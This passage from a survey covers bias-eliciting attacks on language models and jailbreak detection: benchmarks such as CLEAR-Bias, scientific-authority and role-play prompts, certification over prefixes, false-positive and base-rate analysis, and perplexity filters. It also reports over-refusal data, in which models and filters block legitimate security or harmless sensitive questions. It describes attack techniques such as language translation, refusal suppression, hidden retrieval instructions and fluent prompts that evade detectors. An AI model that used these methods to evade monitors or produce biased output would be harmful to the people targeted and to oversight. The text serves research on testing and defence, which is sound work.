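Many attacks fall between these cases. For example, a user may ask the model to play a rude landlord without saying whom the landlord dislikes. Testers can separate the effect of the instruction from the model's own bias by keeping the persona fixed and changing only the group. If the landlord is rude to everyone but ruder to northerners, the extra rudeness does not come from the instruction. The same method works when the prompt fully specifies the bias, since it can reveal unequal refusals, as when a model agrees to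 demean one group but refuses to demean another.

*FLEX* (2025), a benchmark for fairness under attack, mixes bias that an attack reveals with bias that the attack tells the model to show. According to *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, the benchmark takes questions that models usually answer without bias and adds a biased persona, a conflicting goal or small changes to the text. Direct instructions to be biased worked on most of the models tested, though GPT-4 was fairly resistant to conflicting goals. *FLEX* presents the drop in accuracy as evidence of the models' intrinsic bias. That is a fair reading when a trivial change to the text produces a stereotyped answer, but a biased answer given on instruction is mainly evidence that the model follows instructions.

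The distinction also matters for detection. A detector can search the prompt for an instruction to be biased, but an attack that only reveals a bias may use a prompt that contains nothing objectionable.

### From trigger phrases to CLEAR-Bias

The earliest of these attacks used automated search. To find the trigger that made GPT-2 produce racist text, Wallace and colleagues first used racist tweets as the target output. They then found that thirty racist statements they had written themselves, each about ten words long, worked about as well. The search also worked without the user's text.

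The trigger they optimised to produce racism was mostly nonsense and contained no instruction, but it did name a racial group. The result shows that GPT-2 had learned to write racist text and that an attacker could reliably make it do so, but not how often ordinary users would have seen such text. In 2020, Sheng and colleagues used triggers to shift GPT-2's regard for social groups, meaning how favourably its text portrayed them.

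Once models could follow instructions, attackers no longer had to search for inputs that produced biased output. DecodingTrust, a 2023 set of tests for GPT models, placed adversarial instructions in the system prompt and checked whether the model agreed with stereotypes. *Red-Teaming for Inducing Societal Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) attacked models through retrieval, in which a system looks up stored material and adds it to the prompt, and still drew biased replies from models with safety training.

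In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness to Bias Elicitation in Large Language Models*, Cantini, Orsino and colleagues (2025) compared many attacks using the same procedure. Their dataset, CLEAR-Bias, starts with 200 plain prompts about age, disability, ethnicity, gender, religion, sexual orientation, socioeconomic status and three combinations of these. Each prompt asks the model to answer a question or complete a sentence by choosing between two groups. The researchers then rewrote every prompt using three variants of each of seven jailbreak techniques, producing another 4,200 prompts.

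A judge model sorted each reply into one of four classes: a stereotype, the reverse of a stereotype, an unbiased answer or a refusal. For a given category of bias, let $R$, $D$, $S$ and $\bar{S}$ be the shares of refusals, unbiased answers, stereotypes and reversed stereotypes. The safety score is

$$\sigma = \frac{(R + D) + (1 - |S - \bar{S}|)}{2}$$

The score averages robustness, which is higher when a model does not pick a group, and fairness, which is higher when its picks do not lean one way. Cantini and colleagues called a category safe if its score was at least 0.5. This threshold is low because a model that never refused and split its choices evenly between stereotypes and their opposites would reach it.

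On plain prompts, the ten models had an average score of 0.70 for religion but only 0.24 for age and 0.25 for disability. When models picked a group, they nearly always followed the stereotype. GPT-4o mini gave stereotyped replies 78% of the time and reversed stereotypes 7% of the time. This imbalance is better evidence of bias than the overall score, because the format pushes a model to choose a group but not any particular one.

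Most of the attacks discourage refusal or disguise the request while leaving the choice of group to the model, so they tend to reveal the model's own bias instead of instructing it to be biased. The researchers attacked each model only in the categories it had passed. The table gives results for eight of the ten models. The average fall is the mean relative loss of safety across all attacks, and the last column uses the most damaging attack in each attacked category.

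| Model | Plain prompts | Average fall under attack | Worst attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.64 | 9% | 0.48 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.635 | 37% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.57 | 34% | 0.27 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.51 | 10% | 0.40 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.46 | 2% | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | −13% | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o | 0.455 | 17% | 0.31 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.405 | 45% | 0.24 |

Phi-4 and Gemma 2 27B looked almost equally safe on plain prompts but differed widely in safety under attack. The negative figure for Llama 3.1 8B means the average attack made its replies safer, perhaps because obvious manipulation prompted more refusals.

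Translation into less common languages was the most effective technique, reducing safety by 34% on average, and Scottish Gaelic was the most effective of the three languages. Telling the model to avoid the usual wording of a refusal came next, at 30%. A decoy task followed by an instruction to ignore it reduced safety by 29%. Cantini and colleagues call this prompt injection, although the user writes it. Role play averaged only 4%, but its effect varied widely. One variant cut the safety of Gemma 2 27B by 97% and raised that of Llama 3.1 405B by 66%.

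The Gaelic attack worked much better here than in the tests by Souly and colleagues, where it produced mostly useless answers. Picking one of two groups takes little skill, so a loss of competence weakens the attack less. Cantini and colleagues removed refusals caused by misunderstanding the prompt, and they dropped an attack on a model if more than a third of its refusals were of this kind. But a confused model might also guess. With ten prompts per task, random guesses will rarely split exactly five and five, and a model that guessed every time would score about 0.38 on average, well below the threshold for safety. The last column also shows the worst of many small samples, so chance probably makes it look worse than it should.

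The comparison between models has other weaknesses. DeepSeek V3 had passed only four categories and Phi-4 eight, so the two models faced different tests. DeepSeek V3 also served as the judge. Its verdicts matched the correct labels on 87% of 800 sample replies, but the researchers had written those replies, partly from stock phrases, and real ones may be harder to classify.

Newer versions of a model usually did better on plain prompts. For example, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.245 and GPT-4o scored 0.455. Resistance to attack did not always improve as well. Attacks slightly raised the safety of Gemma 7B but cut that of its successor, Gemma 2 27B, by more than a third. Cantini and colleagues suggest that more capable models are better at following the instructions and decoding the disguises that the attacks rely on. These models all date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about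 current products.

Most real requests don't force a choice between two groups. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) criticises tests built on controversial statements because a model that objects to the premise or mentions that bias exists can get the same score as a biased one. It instead uses a program that writes realistic open questions about different groups and revises them to increase the bias in a model's answers. People check the questions before they go into a shared benchmark.

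### Stereotypes presented as scientific findings

In *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Prompts Disguised as Scientific Language*, Ge, Kirtane and colleagues (2025) tested whether apparent scientific authority would make a model produce biased output. They collected real papers on supposed benefits of stereotyping, such as faster judgments, and had a model summarise them one-sidedly. They then gave the summary to the target model with an instruction to continue a neutral conversation in a clearly biased way. GPT-4 scored the replies from 0 (no bias) to 4 (extreme bias), and its scores agreed closely with the researchers' own on a sample of 100.

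Role play and a plain zero-shot request both scored 0 on GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, and a well-known older jailbreak scored only slightly higher. With the scientific summary, the average score was 1.09 for GPT-4, 1.71 for GPT-4o, 2.31 for Llama 3.1 405B, 2.59 for GPT-4o mini and 3.26 for Gemini. Ge and colleagues conclude that stronger models resist better, but Llama 3.1 405B resisted less well than the 70B version, which scored 1.70.

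The attack failed on Claude and o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, because neither would write the summary. A second version, which used invented papers, also failed on Gemini for much the same reason. These failures are encouraging, but they happened while the researchers were preparing the material, so they do not show how the three models would have responded to a summary written by another model.

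The prompt explicitly tells the model to be biased, so the scores measure willingness to comply rather than hidden prejudice. The contrast with the other methods suggests that apparent evidence can make a model less likely to refuse. Removing author and journal names lowered GPT-4o's scores, while simplifying the summary's language raised them slightly, so authority seems to have mattered more than academic style for GPT-4o.

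Two simple defences gave mixed results. Rephrasing the prompt before the model read it reduced GPT-4o's score from 1.71 to 1.01, but the scores of GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 405B rose slightly. Breaking the text into different tokens had almost no effect on GPT-4o and did not help the other two. It is not surprising that rephrasing offers little protection, because it keeps the prompt's meaning, including the instruction to be biased.

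### Red-teaming by people whom the stereotype targets

Researchers outside a group may miss insults that its members would recognise. Kim and colleagues therefore asked 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside the Seoul area to attack language models. Many South Koreans regard such graduates as less able, and employers may screen them out. None of the ten categories in CLEAR-Bias covers this stereotype, and a detector trained on the usual categories might miss it.

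Each participant had 45 minutes and could choose a familiar product, and most chose ChatGPT. They made 82 attempts, averaging nearly seven exchanges each, and judged 52 successful, 14 ambiguous and 16 unsuccessful. Many based their prompts on discrimination they had experienced or witnessed. One participant, a private tutor, imagined what a parent might say to a friend after interviewing a tutor from a regional university.

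The most common strategy, telling the model to play a prejudiced character, worked in 26 of 37 attempts. This alone is instructed bias, but participants also recorded what the models added. In 17 cases the output included a prejudice that the prompt had not mentioned, and in 35 it assumed that regional universities were inferior. In 27 cases it described discrimination as normal without criticising it. Some of the ambiguous cases were replies to prompts in which participants had asked for the stereotype too directly, which suggests that they were making a similar distinction between revealed and instructed bias.

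The work also affected the participants. Kim and colleagues gave them psychological questionnaires before and after the task. The table gives the changes as Cohen's $d$, the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes. By convention, a $d$ of 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| Measure | Change after the task | Cohen's $d$ |
|---|---|---|
| Distress | Increased | 1.08 |
| Negative emotion | Increased | 1.00 |
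| Awareness of stigma | Increased | 0.71 |
| Esteem for their group | Decreased | 0.47 |
| Individual self-esteem | No significant change | |
| Positive emotion | No significant change | |

Five of the 20 participants had reactions so worrying that the researchers recommended follow-up support. Some participants said that the replies felt like the voice of society as a whole, because the model had learned from so many people. One man felt ashamed of having repeatedly tried to get a model to call him inferior, even though all his attacks failed.

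Participants also described a stronger sense of agency. They took pride in successful attacks and hoped their work would protect others, and 14 of them wanted more time. This evidence comes only from interviews, while the evidence of distress also comes from questionnaires.

Kim and colleagues had no comparison group, so they could not separate the effect of the models' replies from that of recalling discrimination or writing hostile prompts. They also measured only immediate effects. They had screened out seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, so less careful recruitment could do more harm. The participants believed that their experience helped them attack more effectively. Their prompts make this plausible, but the study could not test it because no outsiders attempted the same task.

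### Certifying a model over many prefixes

A list of successful attacks shows that a model can fail, but not how often it would fail on similar inputs. LLMCert-B, the method that Chaudhary and colleagues introduced, estimates this for a whole family of inputs. The tester chooses a set of counterfactual prompts and a distribution of prefixes, which are pieces of text to put in front of them. The program draws a prefix at random, adds it to every prompt in the set and sends the prompts to the model. A bias detector $D$ then compares the replies and returns 0 if it finds no bias. The quantity of interest is

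$$C = \Pr_{P \sim \Delta}\left[D(L(P_1), \ldots, L(P_s)) = 0\right]$$

where $L$ is the model, $\Delta$ is the distribution of prompt sets, and $P_1$ to $P_s$ are the prompts in one set. Because every prompt gets the same prefix, a difference between the replies cannot come from the prefix alone. The method can therefore reveal unequal treatment even when the prefix encourages bias in general terms.

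The number of possible prefixes is far too large to test them all. Chaudhary and colleagues drew 50 for each certificate and used the Clopper–Pearson method, a standard way to turn a count of successes into a range for the true probability. If the model gives unbiased replies for 45 of 50 prefixes, the 95% range is about 0.78 to 0.97. If it does so for all 50, the upper limit is 1 and the lower limit is

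$$0.025^{1/50} \approx 0.93$$

Even with a perfect result, the model could therefore still produce biased output on up to 7% of prefixes. Raising the lower limit to 0.99 would require testing about 370 prefixes with no failures.

Chaudhary and colleagues tested nine models with prefixes made from random tokens or from altered mixtures of known jailbreaks. For open models, they also made small random changes to the numbers that represent a jailbreak inside the model. In 250 tests of gender bias without a prefix, every model gave unbiased responses at least 99% of the time. With the jailbreak mixtures, the average range for unbiased responses was 92% to 100% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 80% to 96% for GPT-4, 44% to 67% for GPT-3.5 and 22% to 42% for Mistral 7B. GPT-4's responses were unbiased 99.9% of the time with the main jailbreak unaltered, so testing that prompt alone would not have revealed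 its weakness to the altered mixtures.

The bound covers the average prefix from the chosen distribution, not the worst one. If one prefix in a thousand always produces bias, the true probability of an unbiased result could still be 0.999, and 50 random draws would miss the bad prefix about 95% of the time. The certificate would be correct, but an attacker who knew that prefix would succeed every time. The guarantee also does not cover other prompts, other kinds of prefix or a later version of the model.

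The certificate also depends on the bias detector. The gender detector matched human judgment in 76% of cases, so the certificate limits the rate of bias the detector would report, which may differ from the rate people would see. A model that refuses every request counts as unbiased, which explains some of the good results for GPT-4, Claude and Llama. *Lumos* (2025), a later framework for certifying language models, uses the same basic design for bias, in which both prompts in a pair share a random prefix and a judge compares the replies.

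### A difference that no single reply shows

Suppose a bank uses a model to recommend whether to approve loans. A tester sends 500 prompts that name one group and 500 matching prompts that name another. The model recommends approval for 72% of the first 500 and 64% of the others. The two-proportion test compares this gap with the variation that chance would produce if both groups had the same true approval rate. The pooled rate is 68%, so

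$$z = \frac{0.72 - 0.64}{\sqrt{0.68 \times 0.32 \times \left(\frac{1}{500} + \frac{1}{500}\right)}} \approx 2.7$$

If the true rates were equal, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur less than 1% of the time. With only 100 prompts per group, the same percentages would give a $z$ of about 1.2, which is weak evidence.

The test treats the 1,000 replies as independent, but the prompts are matched, which allows a more precise comparison. Suppose that in 70 of the 500 pairs only the favoured group was approved, and in 30 only the other group was. McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs where the decisions differ, gives $z = (70-30)/\sqrt{70+30} = 4$. Random variation should favour each group about equally often, so the imbalance between the two counts matters more than their total. The tester would still need to try paraphrased prompts to check whether the particular wording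 had caused the gap.

None of the replies has to contain a stereotype or a rude word. The model rejected 180 applications from the less favoured group. At the other group's rate it would have rejected 140, and nothing in the text identifies the extra 40. A detector that judges one exchange at a time cannot find the bias, because the bias is a difference between rates. An attacker could exploit this by, for example, hiding an instruction in a document the model consults that tells it to be slightly stricter with one group. A detector might catch the instruction if it scans the document, but it would find only ordinary rejections in the replies.

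Testers can monitor for this by regularly sending the finished product sets of prompts that differ only in the group. The tests use the product's real system prompt and documents. However, they cover only the situations the testers think of, and could miss an attack that affects a single customer's files.

Monitoring real requests in batches would cover actual use, but comparing groups would be harder. The monitor would need a record of each decision, the applicant's group and the factors that may legitimately affect the outcome, such as income. Without those factors, an eight-point gap might only reflect differences between the applications. Many requests don't state the applicant's group, and guessing it from a name introduces errors and privacy problems. Frequent comparisons would also produce more false alarms, because each one is another chance for a mistake.

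The attacks and tests by Cantini, Chaudhary, Ge, Kim and their colleagues all used prompts written for the purpose. None of these studies looked for a gap in live traffic, so they do not estimate how long a monitor would take to detect one or how often it would raise a false alarm.

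## What a detector decides, and why rare attacks are hard to flag

Researchers use "detection" for at least three different tasks, and a system that does one well may be useless for another. Whatever the task, nearly all traffic is harmless, so a detector that rarely makes mistakes can still raise far more false alarms than correct ones.

### Three tasks under one name

Anomaly detection flags inputs unlike normal traffic. It needs only examples of normal use, so it may catch new kinds of attack. Classification flags known kinds of harm and usually needs labelled examples of them. Monitoring is meant to infer what a user is doing from a series of exchanges, sometimes over weeks.

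Computer security has long had a similar division. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), contrasted anomaly detection with signature detection, which looks for patterns defined in advance as undesirable. Signature detection works well on known attacks but needs constant updating. Anomaly detection can catch new attacks, but an intruder may be able to get the system to treat bad behaviour as normal. Axelsson also asked how much a system must observe before anyone can say it has missed an attack. This matters when a conversation escalates, because a detector that has flagged nothing after three messages has not necessarily failed.

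Work on jailbreaks often merges these tasks. A 2025 survey of jailbreak guardrails, also titled *SoK*, groups trained classifiers with statistical signals. The table shows how each approach would probably handle four cases.

| Case | Anomaly detection | Classification | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual but harmless: a chess game annotated in Latin | Flags it wrongly | Passes it | Passes it |
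| Fluent jailbreak: a harmful request inside a short story | Probably misses it | Catches it if it resembles the training examples | May notice earlier failed attempts |
| Plain harmful request | May miss it, since the wording is ordinary | Catches it | Can show whether the user persists |
| Legitimate security question: an administrator asks how attackers exploit a flaw | Probably passes it | May flag it wrongly | May find evidence of honest work |

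The security question is the hardest case because an attacker could send the same words. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from an authorised competition in defending computer networks, and models refused to help in 12.2% of them. They refused 30.5% of prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of equivalent prompts without such words. Here the models themselves refused, but a classifier could make the same mistake if it learned to associate those words with attacks.

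Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, propose judging a request by its technical content instead of the user's stated intent. Their criteria include how much an answer would help an attacker, how much it would help a defender, and how often legitimate users make such requests. This makes lying about one's purpose less useful. But an administrator and an attacker who make the same request get the same answer, so whoever sets the policy has to weigh the benefit to one against the danger from the other.

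### Thresholds and the ROC curve

Most detectors give each exchange $x$ a score $s(x)$ and flag it if the score exceeds a threshold $\tau$. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of attacks that the detector flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless exchanges that it flags:

$$\mathrm{TPR}(\tau) = \Pr[s(x) > \tau \mid \text{attack}], \qquad \mathrm{FPR}(\tau) = \Pr[s(x) > \tau \mid \text{harmless}]$$

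Raising the threshold lowers both the true positive rate and the false positive rate. To keep the false positive rate at or below 1%, a developer can score a large sample of harmless exchanges and set the threshold just above the lowest 99% of the scores.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a detector's true positive rate against its false positive rate as the threshold changes. The curve runs from flagging nothing to flagging everything, and random guessing gives a diagonal line between those points. Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, or AUROC. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless exchange, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

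The AUROC can mislead because it covers every false positive rate from 0 to 100%, and a busy service can use only the lowest rates. Suppose detector A scores half of all attacks above every harmless exchange but cannot distinguish the other half from normal traffic. It can catch half the attacks with no false alarms, and its AUROC is 0.75. Detector B scores every attack above 90% of harmless exchanges but below the remaining 10%. Its AUROC is higher, at 0.90, but it catches nothing until it flags a tenth of all harmless traffic.

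Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, found this problem in real detectors. They tested twelve families of published attacks on four small open models and set the detection thresholds using prompts from real users. The table gives the average share of attacks caught on Llama 3 8B. MTK, an anomaly detector introduced in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), compares a prompt with known harmless and harmful ones at each layer of the model.

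| Detector | AUROC | Caught at a 5% budget | Caught at a 1% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.962 | 74.2% | 17.4% |
| GradSafe, which reads gradients | 0.947 | 64.6% | 20.0% |
| Linear probe on activations | 0.938 | 68.3% | 41.6% |
| Windowed perplexity, which flags improbable text | 0.595 | 23.3% | 16.0% |
| HiddenDetect, which looks for signs of refusal | 0.591 | 8.5% | 1.2% |

MTK has the highest AUROC, but at a 1% budget it catches less than half as many attacks as the probe. The perplexity detector's AUROC is little better than chance, yet at that budget it almost matches MTK. The perplexity detector resembles detector A because it catches every example of one suffix attack and does poorly on fluent prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues warn against treating the results as a ranking, partly because they had to adapt GradSafe and HiddenDetect for this model. At a 1% budget, the probe's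 41.6% was still the best average of any internal detector on any of the four models.

An average over attack families can also hide a near-total failure on one of them. On the same suffix attack, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 on Llama 3 but caught only 0.2% of the prompts at a 5% false positive budget. On Llama 2, it caught 11.4% of them when the measured false positive rate was 5.4%, and all of them when the rate was 7.6%. Most of the attack prompts scored just below the threshold. An attacker who knew which family the detector misses would use that one.

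The threshold also depends on what the developer counts as normal traffic. When Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold for a 5% false positive rate on a curated set of instructions, MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the model. They had set the threshold with only 200 prompts, so some error was likely, but chance would rarely push the rate above about 9%. Resetting the threshold on real traffic cut MTK's average detection on Llama 2 from 96.5% to 57.0%, because much of its apparent success had come from flagging more prompts of every kind, harmless ones included.

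### The base-rate problem

Suppose a provider handles 10 million exchanges, of which 1 in 100,000 is an attack. Its detector has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.05%. The provider then checks every flagged exchange a second time, which keeps 95% of the correct flags and 2% of the false ones.

| | Attacks | Harmless exchanges | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
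| All traffic | 100 | 9,999,900 | |
| Flagged by the detector | 95 | About 5,000 | 1.9% |
| Still flagged after the second check | About 90 | About 100 | 47% |

The detector is right about 99.95% of harmless exchanges, but there are so many of them that its few mistakes swamp the 95 attacks. If $\pi$ is the base rate, meaning the share of exchanges that are attacks, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that a flag is real, also called the precision:

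$$\Pr[\text{attack} \mid \text{flag}] = \frac{\pi \cdot \mathrm{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \mathrm{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \mathrm{FPR}}$$

Catching all 100 attacks would raise the precision only from 1.9% to 2.0%, whereas halving the false positive rate would nearly double it. For half the flags to be real attacks without a second check, the detector would have to wrongly flag no more than about one in 105,000 harmless exchanges.

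The 47% figure depends on the second check's errors being independent of the detector's. If a developer measured the 2% error rate on ordinary harmless exchanges, it may not hold for the 5,000 harmless exchanges that the detector flagged. Those are likely to be harder to classify, such as worried parents' questions about poisons, and the second check may well misclassify them too. If the second check kept 20% of them instead of 2%, only about 8% of the remaining flags would be real attacks. The real attacks that it drops may also be the ones that barely exceeded the detector's threshold.

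Axelsson made the same argument about intrusions into computer networks. He imagined a small site producing a million log records a day and suffering two intrusions, each affecting ten records, for a base rate of 2 in 100,000. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. With a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be real. He concluded that false alarms, not missed intrusions, limit how useful such a system can be.

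He also assumed that people would not put up with a system if half its alarms were false. Nobody had tested this in computer security, but studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills suggested that most would have stopped trusting the system by that point.

How bad the problem is depends on what counts as an attack. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) uses a base rate of 8%, taken from studies of malicious queries to deployed chatbots. *StepShield* (2026), which tests monitors of AI agents, has a rate of 8.1% in its test set. The best monitor it tested caught 95.4% of the bad behaviour with a false positive rate of 5.6%, so about 60% of its alarms were real. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, the same monitor would raise almost 5,900 false alarms for every real one. A rate of 8% may be reasonable for misuse of every kind, including insults, but it would be far too high for serious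 attempts to get help with a weapon.

In the same way, a test set can make a detector look better than it is. *Detecting Jailbreak Attempts in Clinical Training LLMs Through Automated Linguistic Feature Extraction* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers meant to detect medical students who were misusing a simulated patient. About 75% of the most precise classifier's flags were correct, but 61 of the 281 test prompts (about 22%) were jailbreak attempts. If only one prompt in a hundred were an attempt and the error rates stayed the same, only about 10% of its flags would be correct.

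Low precision matters most when acting on a flag takes a lot of time or could harm someone. If a reviewer needed five minutes per flag, the detector in the example would create about 425 hours of work, and the second check would cut this to about 16. Closing an account over one flag would be unfair if 98% of flags were false. But if a flag only blocks a reply, the detector wrongly blocks one harmless exchange in 2,000, which a provider may accept. Some providers accept far more false flags where the possible harm is severe. Anthropic did so with Claude Fable 5, whose filters initially reacted to the question "What is protein?", according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

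### Tests at low false positive rates

Recent studies have begun to report results at fixed, low false positive rates. For *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), Piet, Chow and colleagues collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries from ten months of 2023. At a 1% false positive rate, the public classifier PromptGuard missed 13.1% of the jailbreaks. A detector that the researchers retrained every week on its own past decisions missed 0.2%, or 0.3% at a stricter false positive rate of 0.1%.

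Without regular retraining, a detector trained on the first month's data went from missing 0.2% of jailbreaks at the start to missing 5.5% nine months later, as users invented new prompts.

These results are much better than those in *Beyond AUROC*, but the task was easier. Piet and colleagues trained their detector on human-written jailbreaks shared online and tested it on more of the same general type. Tehabsim and colleagues took internal detectors trained mainly on plain harmful requests and tested them on a wider range of attacks. Neither study included attackers who changed their prompts to avoid the detector.

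Even the retrained detector would struggle with very rare attacks. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, a detector that caught 99.7% of attacks with a false positive rate of 0.1% would be right in only about 1% of its flags. These test sets are also too small to show that a detector has a much lower false positive rate. At 0.1%, the 19,650 harmless queries produce about 20 false alarms, enough for a rough estimate. To be 95% confident that the false positive rate is below 1 in 100,000, a tester would need about 300,000 harmless exchanges with no false alarms.

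A detector can have a low false positive rate simply because it rarely flags anything. *Safety-Flag* (2026) compared four guard classifiers with general-purpose language models on the same items.

| Detector | False alarms | Missed harm |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% |
| General-purpose models (average) | 32.9% | 18.2% |

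ShieldGemma raised the fewest false alarms but missed half the harmful items. It may use a stricter threshold than WildGuard, in which case the two could have similar ROC curves. WildGuard raised fewer false alarms and missed fewer harmful items than both Aegis and the average general-purpose model, so a different threshold alone cannot explain its lead over them. Overlap between a guard's training data and the test items might explain part of that lead.

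### Harmless prompts that sound harmful

A false positive rate measured on ordinary prompts is a poor guide to the rate on sensitive ones. XSTest, a widely used test of this problem, contains 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones and 200 unsafe prompts. A classifier in *Safe Transformer* (2026) led its model to refuse 99.5% of the unsafe prompts but answer only 32% of the safe ones. It blocked a question about how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program.

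*Beyond the Prompt* (2026) found the same gap in diffusion language models, which refine many tokens at once instead of writing them in order. With either of two existing defences, the models refused fewer than 1% of ordinary science, maths and coding questions. On XSTest, the undefended model refused 12% of prompts, and the defences raised that rate by 8 and 16 percentage points.

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect on eight jailbreak detectors. They set each one to flag about 5% of ordinary prompts, then tested it on harmless prompts from OR-Bench, a larger collection of the same kind. The false positive rate ranged from 2% for their own MTK to 55% for SelfDefend, which uses a second language model to judge the prompt. SelfDefend also caught 99% of the attacks, the most of any detector.

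Adding harmless but sensitive examples to the training data reduced SelfDefend's false positive rate to 26% without reducing the share of attacks it caught. Other detectors produced fewer false positives but also caught fewer attacks. For example, SaP's false positive rate fell from 3% to 1%, but the share of attacks it caught fell from 73% to 41%. MTK's 2% false positive rate is less impressive than it looks, because a quarter of the harmless prompts it uses for comparison also came from OR-Bench.

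Over-flagging makes the base-rate problem worse. Suppose 1% of the 10 million exchanges are harmless but sensitive, and the detector flags 20% of them but only 0.05% of the rest. It would raise about 25,000 false alarms, compared with 5,000 if it flagged 0.05% of all exchanges. Four-fifths of the 25,000 would come from the sensitive 1%, where nurses, security staff and crime novelists are most likely to be.

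## Detectors that look for unusual inputs or internal activity

Many attacks leave traces that have little to do with the subject of the request. The text may be improbable, the attack may stop working after a small change to the prompt, or the model may process the prompt in an unusual way. Detectors that look for these traces need few or no examples of attacks. Researchers introduced most of these methods in 2023 and 2024 and tested them on models that are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

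### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, define it for a text $x$ of $t$ tokens as

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left[-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right]$$

where $x_{<i}$ is everything before token $i$. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. A suffix from GCG, the gradient-based search, usually scores far higher because its tokens do not follow from one another.

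Alon and Kamfonas ran GCG against Vicuna-7B to produce 1,407 prompts, then measured their perplexity with GPT-2. Apart from prompts that still ended in the search's starting text, all scored above 200, and nearly 90% scored above 1,000. But some of the roughly 175,000 ordinary prompts in the study scored ten times higher than the attacks. These ordinary prompts were often very short, or contained code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English.

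A suffix attack is rarely short, because it contains a whole request as well as the suffix. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a classifier on two numbers, perplexity and length. It caught 355 of the 359 suffix attacks in the test data, and their published scores imply about one false alarm among roughly 26,000 ordinary prompts. But the test was easy. All the suffix attacks came from one search method applied to 67 requests, with about 21 prompts per request, so the training data probably contained near-copies of the test prompts.

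The same classifier caught none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks in the test data, even though its training data included other examples of this kind. These jailbreaks were similar to ordinary prompts in perplexity and length.

Averaging over a whole prompt can also hide a suffix. Suppose a prompt has 180 ordinary tokens with a perplexity of 20, followed by a 20-token suffix with a perplexity of 10,000. The perplexity of the whole prompt is

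$$\exp(0.9 \ln 20 + 0.1 \ln 10{,}000) \approx 37$$

Many harmless prompts score 37. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, therefore also scored prompts in windows of ten tokens and flagged any prompt with a window above the threshold. In the example, a window entirely inside the suffix would score 10,000, and a window half inside it would score about 450.

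The filter's threshold is the highest score of any plain request in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, so the filter passes all of those requests and flags only text that is more unusual. Across five models, the windowed filter caught every standard GCG prompt, and a filter that scored whole prompts missed at most 1% of them.

The filters also flagged many ordinary instructions, 6.3% on average when they scored whole prompts and 8.9% when they scored windows. Shorter windows make it easier for one odd phrase to trigger the filter. The windowed filter flagged 2.5% of ordinary instructions when ChatGLM computed the perplexity and 16.2% when Guanaco did. Jain and colleagues thought rejecting one harmless request in ten would be untenable, and suggested sending flagged prompts to other defences instead of blocking them.

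Fluent attacks pass these filters because their text is probable. A language model picks tokens it considers likely, so a jailbreak written by one model will usually have low perplexity when another model scores it. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports tests of a perplexity filter set to flag 1% of harmless email tasks, using prompt injections that nobody had adapted to the filter. The filter caught 75% of the injections with gibberish suffixes on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 68.75% on Gemini 1.5 Pro, but none of the injections from two attacks that write fluent text.

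Even an automated search can avoid gibberish. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), BEAST, an attack that builds its suffix from tokens the model already finds likely, raised a prompt's maximum perplexity in only 2 of 21 examples and its average perplexity in 9. Perplexity varied so much between prompts that any threshold would have produced many errors, and the paper concludes that perplexity filtering is useful only alongside other defences. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information*, presented at a 2025 workshop, tries to label individual tokens instead, using their neighbours as well as their probabilities. This could locate a gibberish suffix more precisely, but the tokens in a fluent attack would still be probable.

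Computing perplexity takes very little computation. A model as small as GPT-2 can process the prompt once, or the provider can use the probabilities that its main model already computes when it processes the prompt.

### Changing the prompt and checking again

Suffixes found by automated search are also fragile. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, found that changing 10% of a GCG suffix's characters at random could cut its success rate to below 1%, from 98% on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2. An ordinary question usually survives a few typing errors, so this fragility can reveal an attack. Their method works as follows:

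1. Make $N$ copies of the prompt and randomly change a fixed share of the characters in each.
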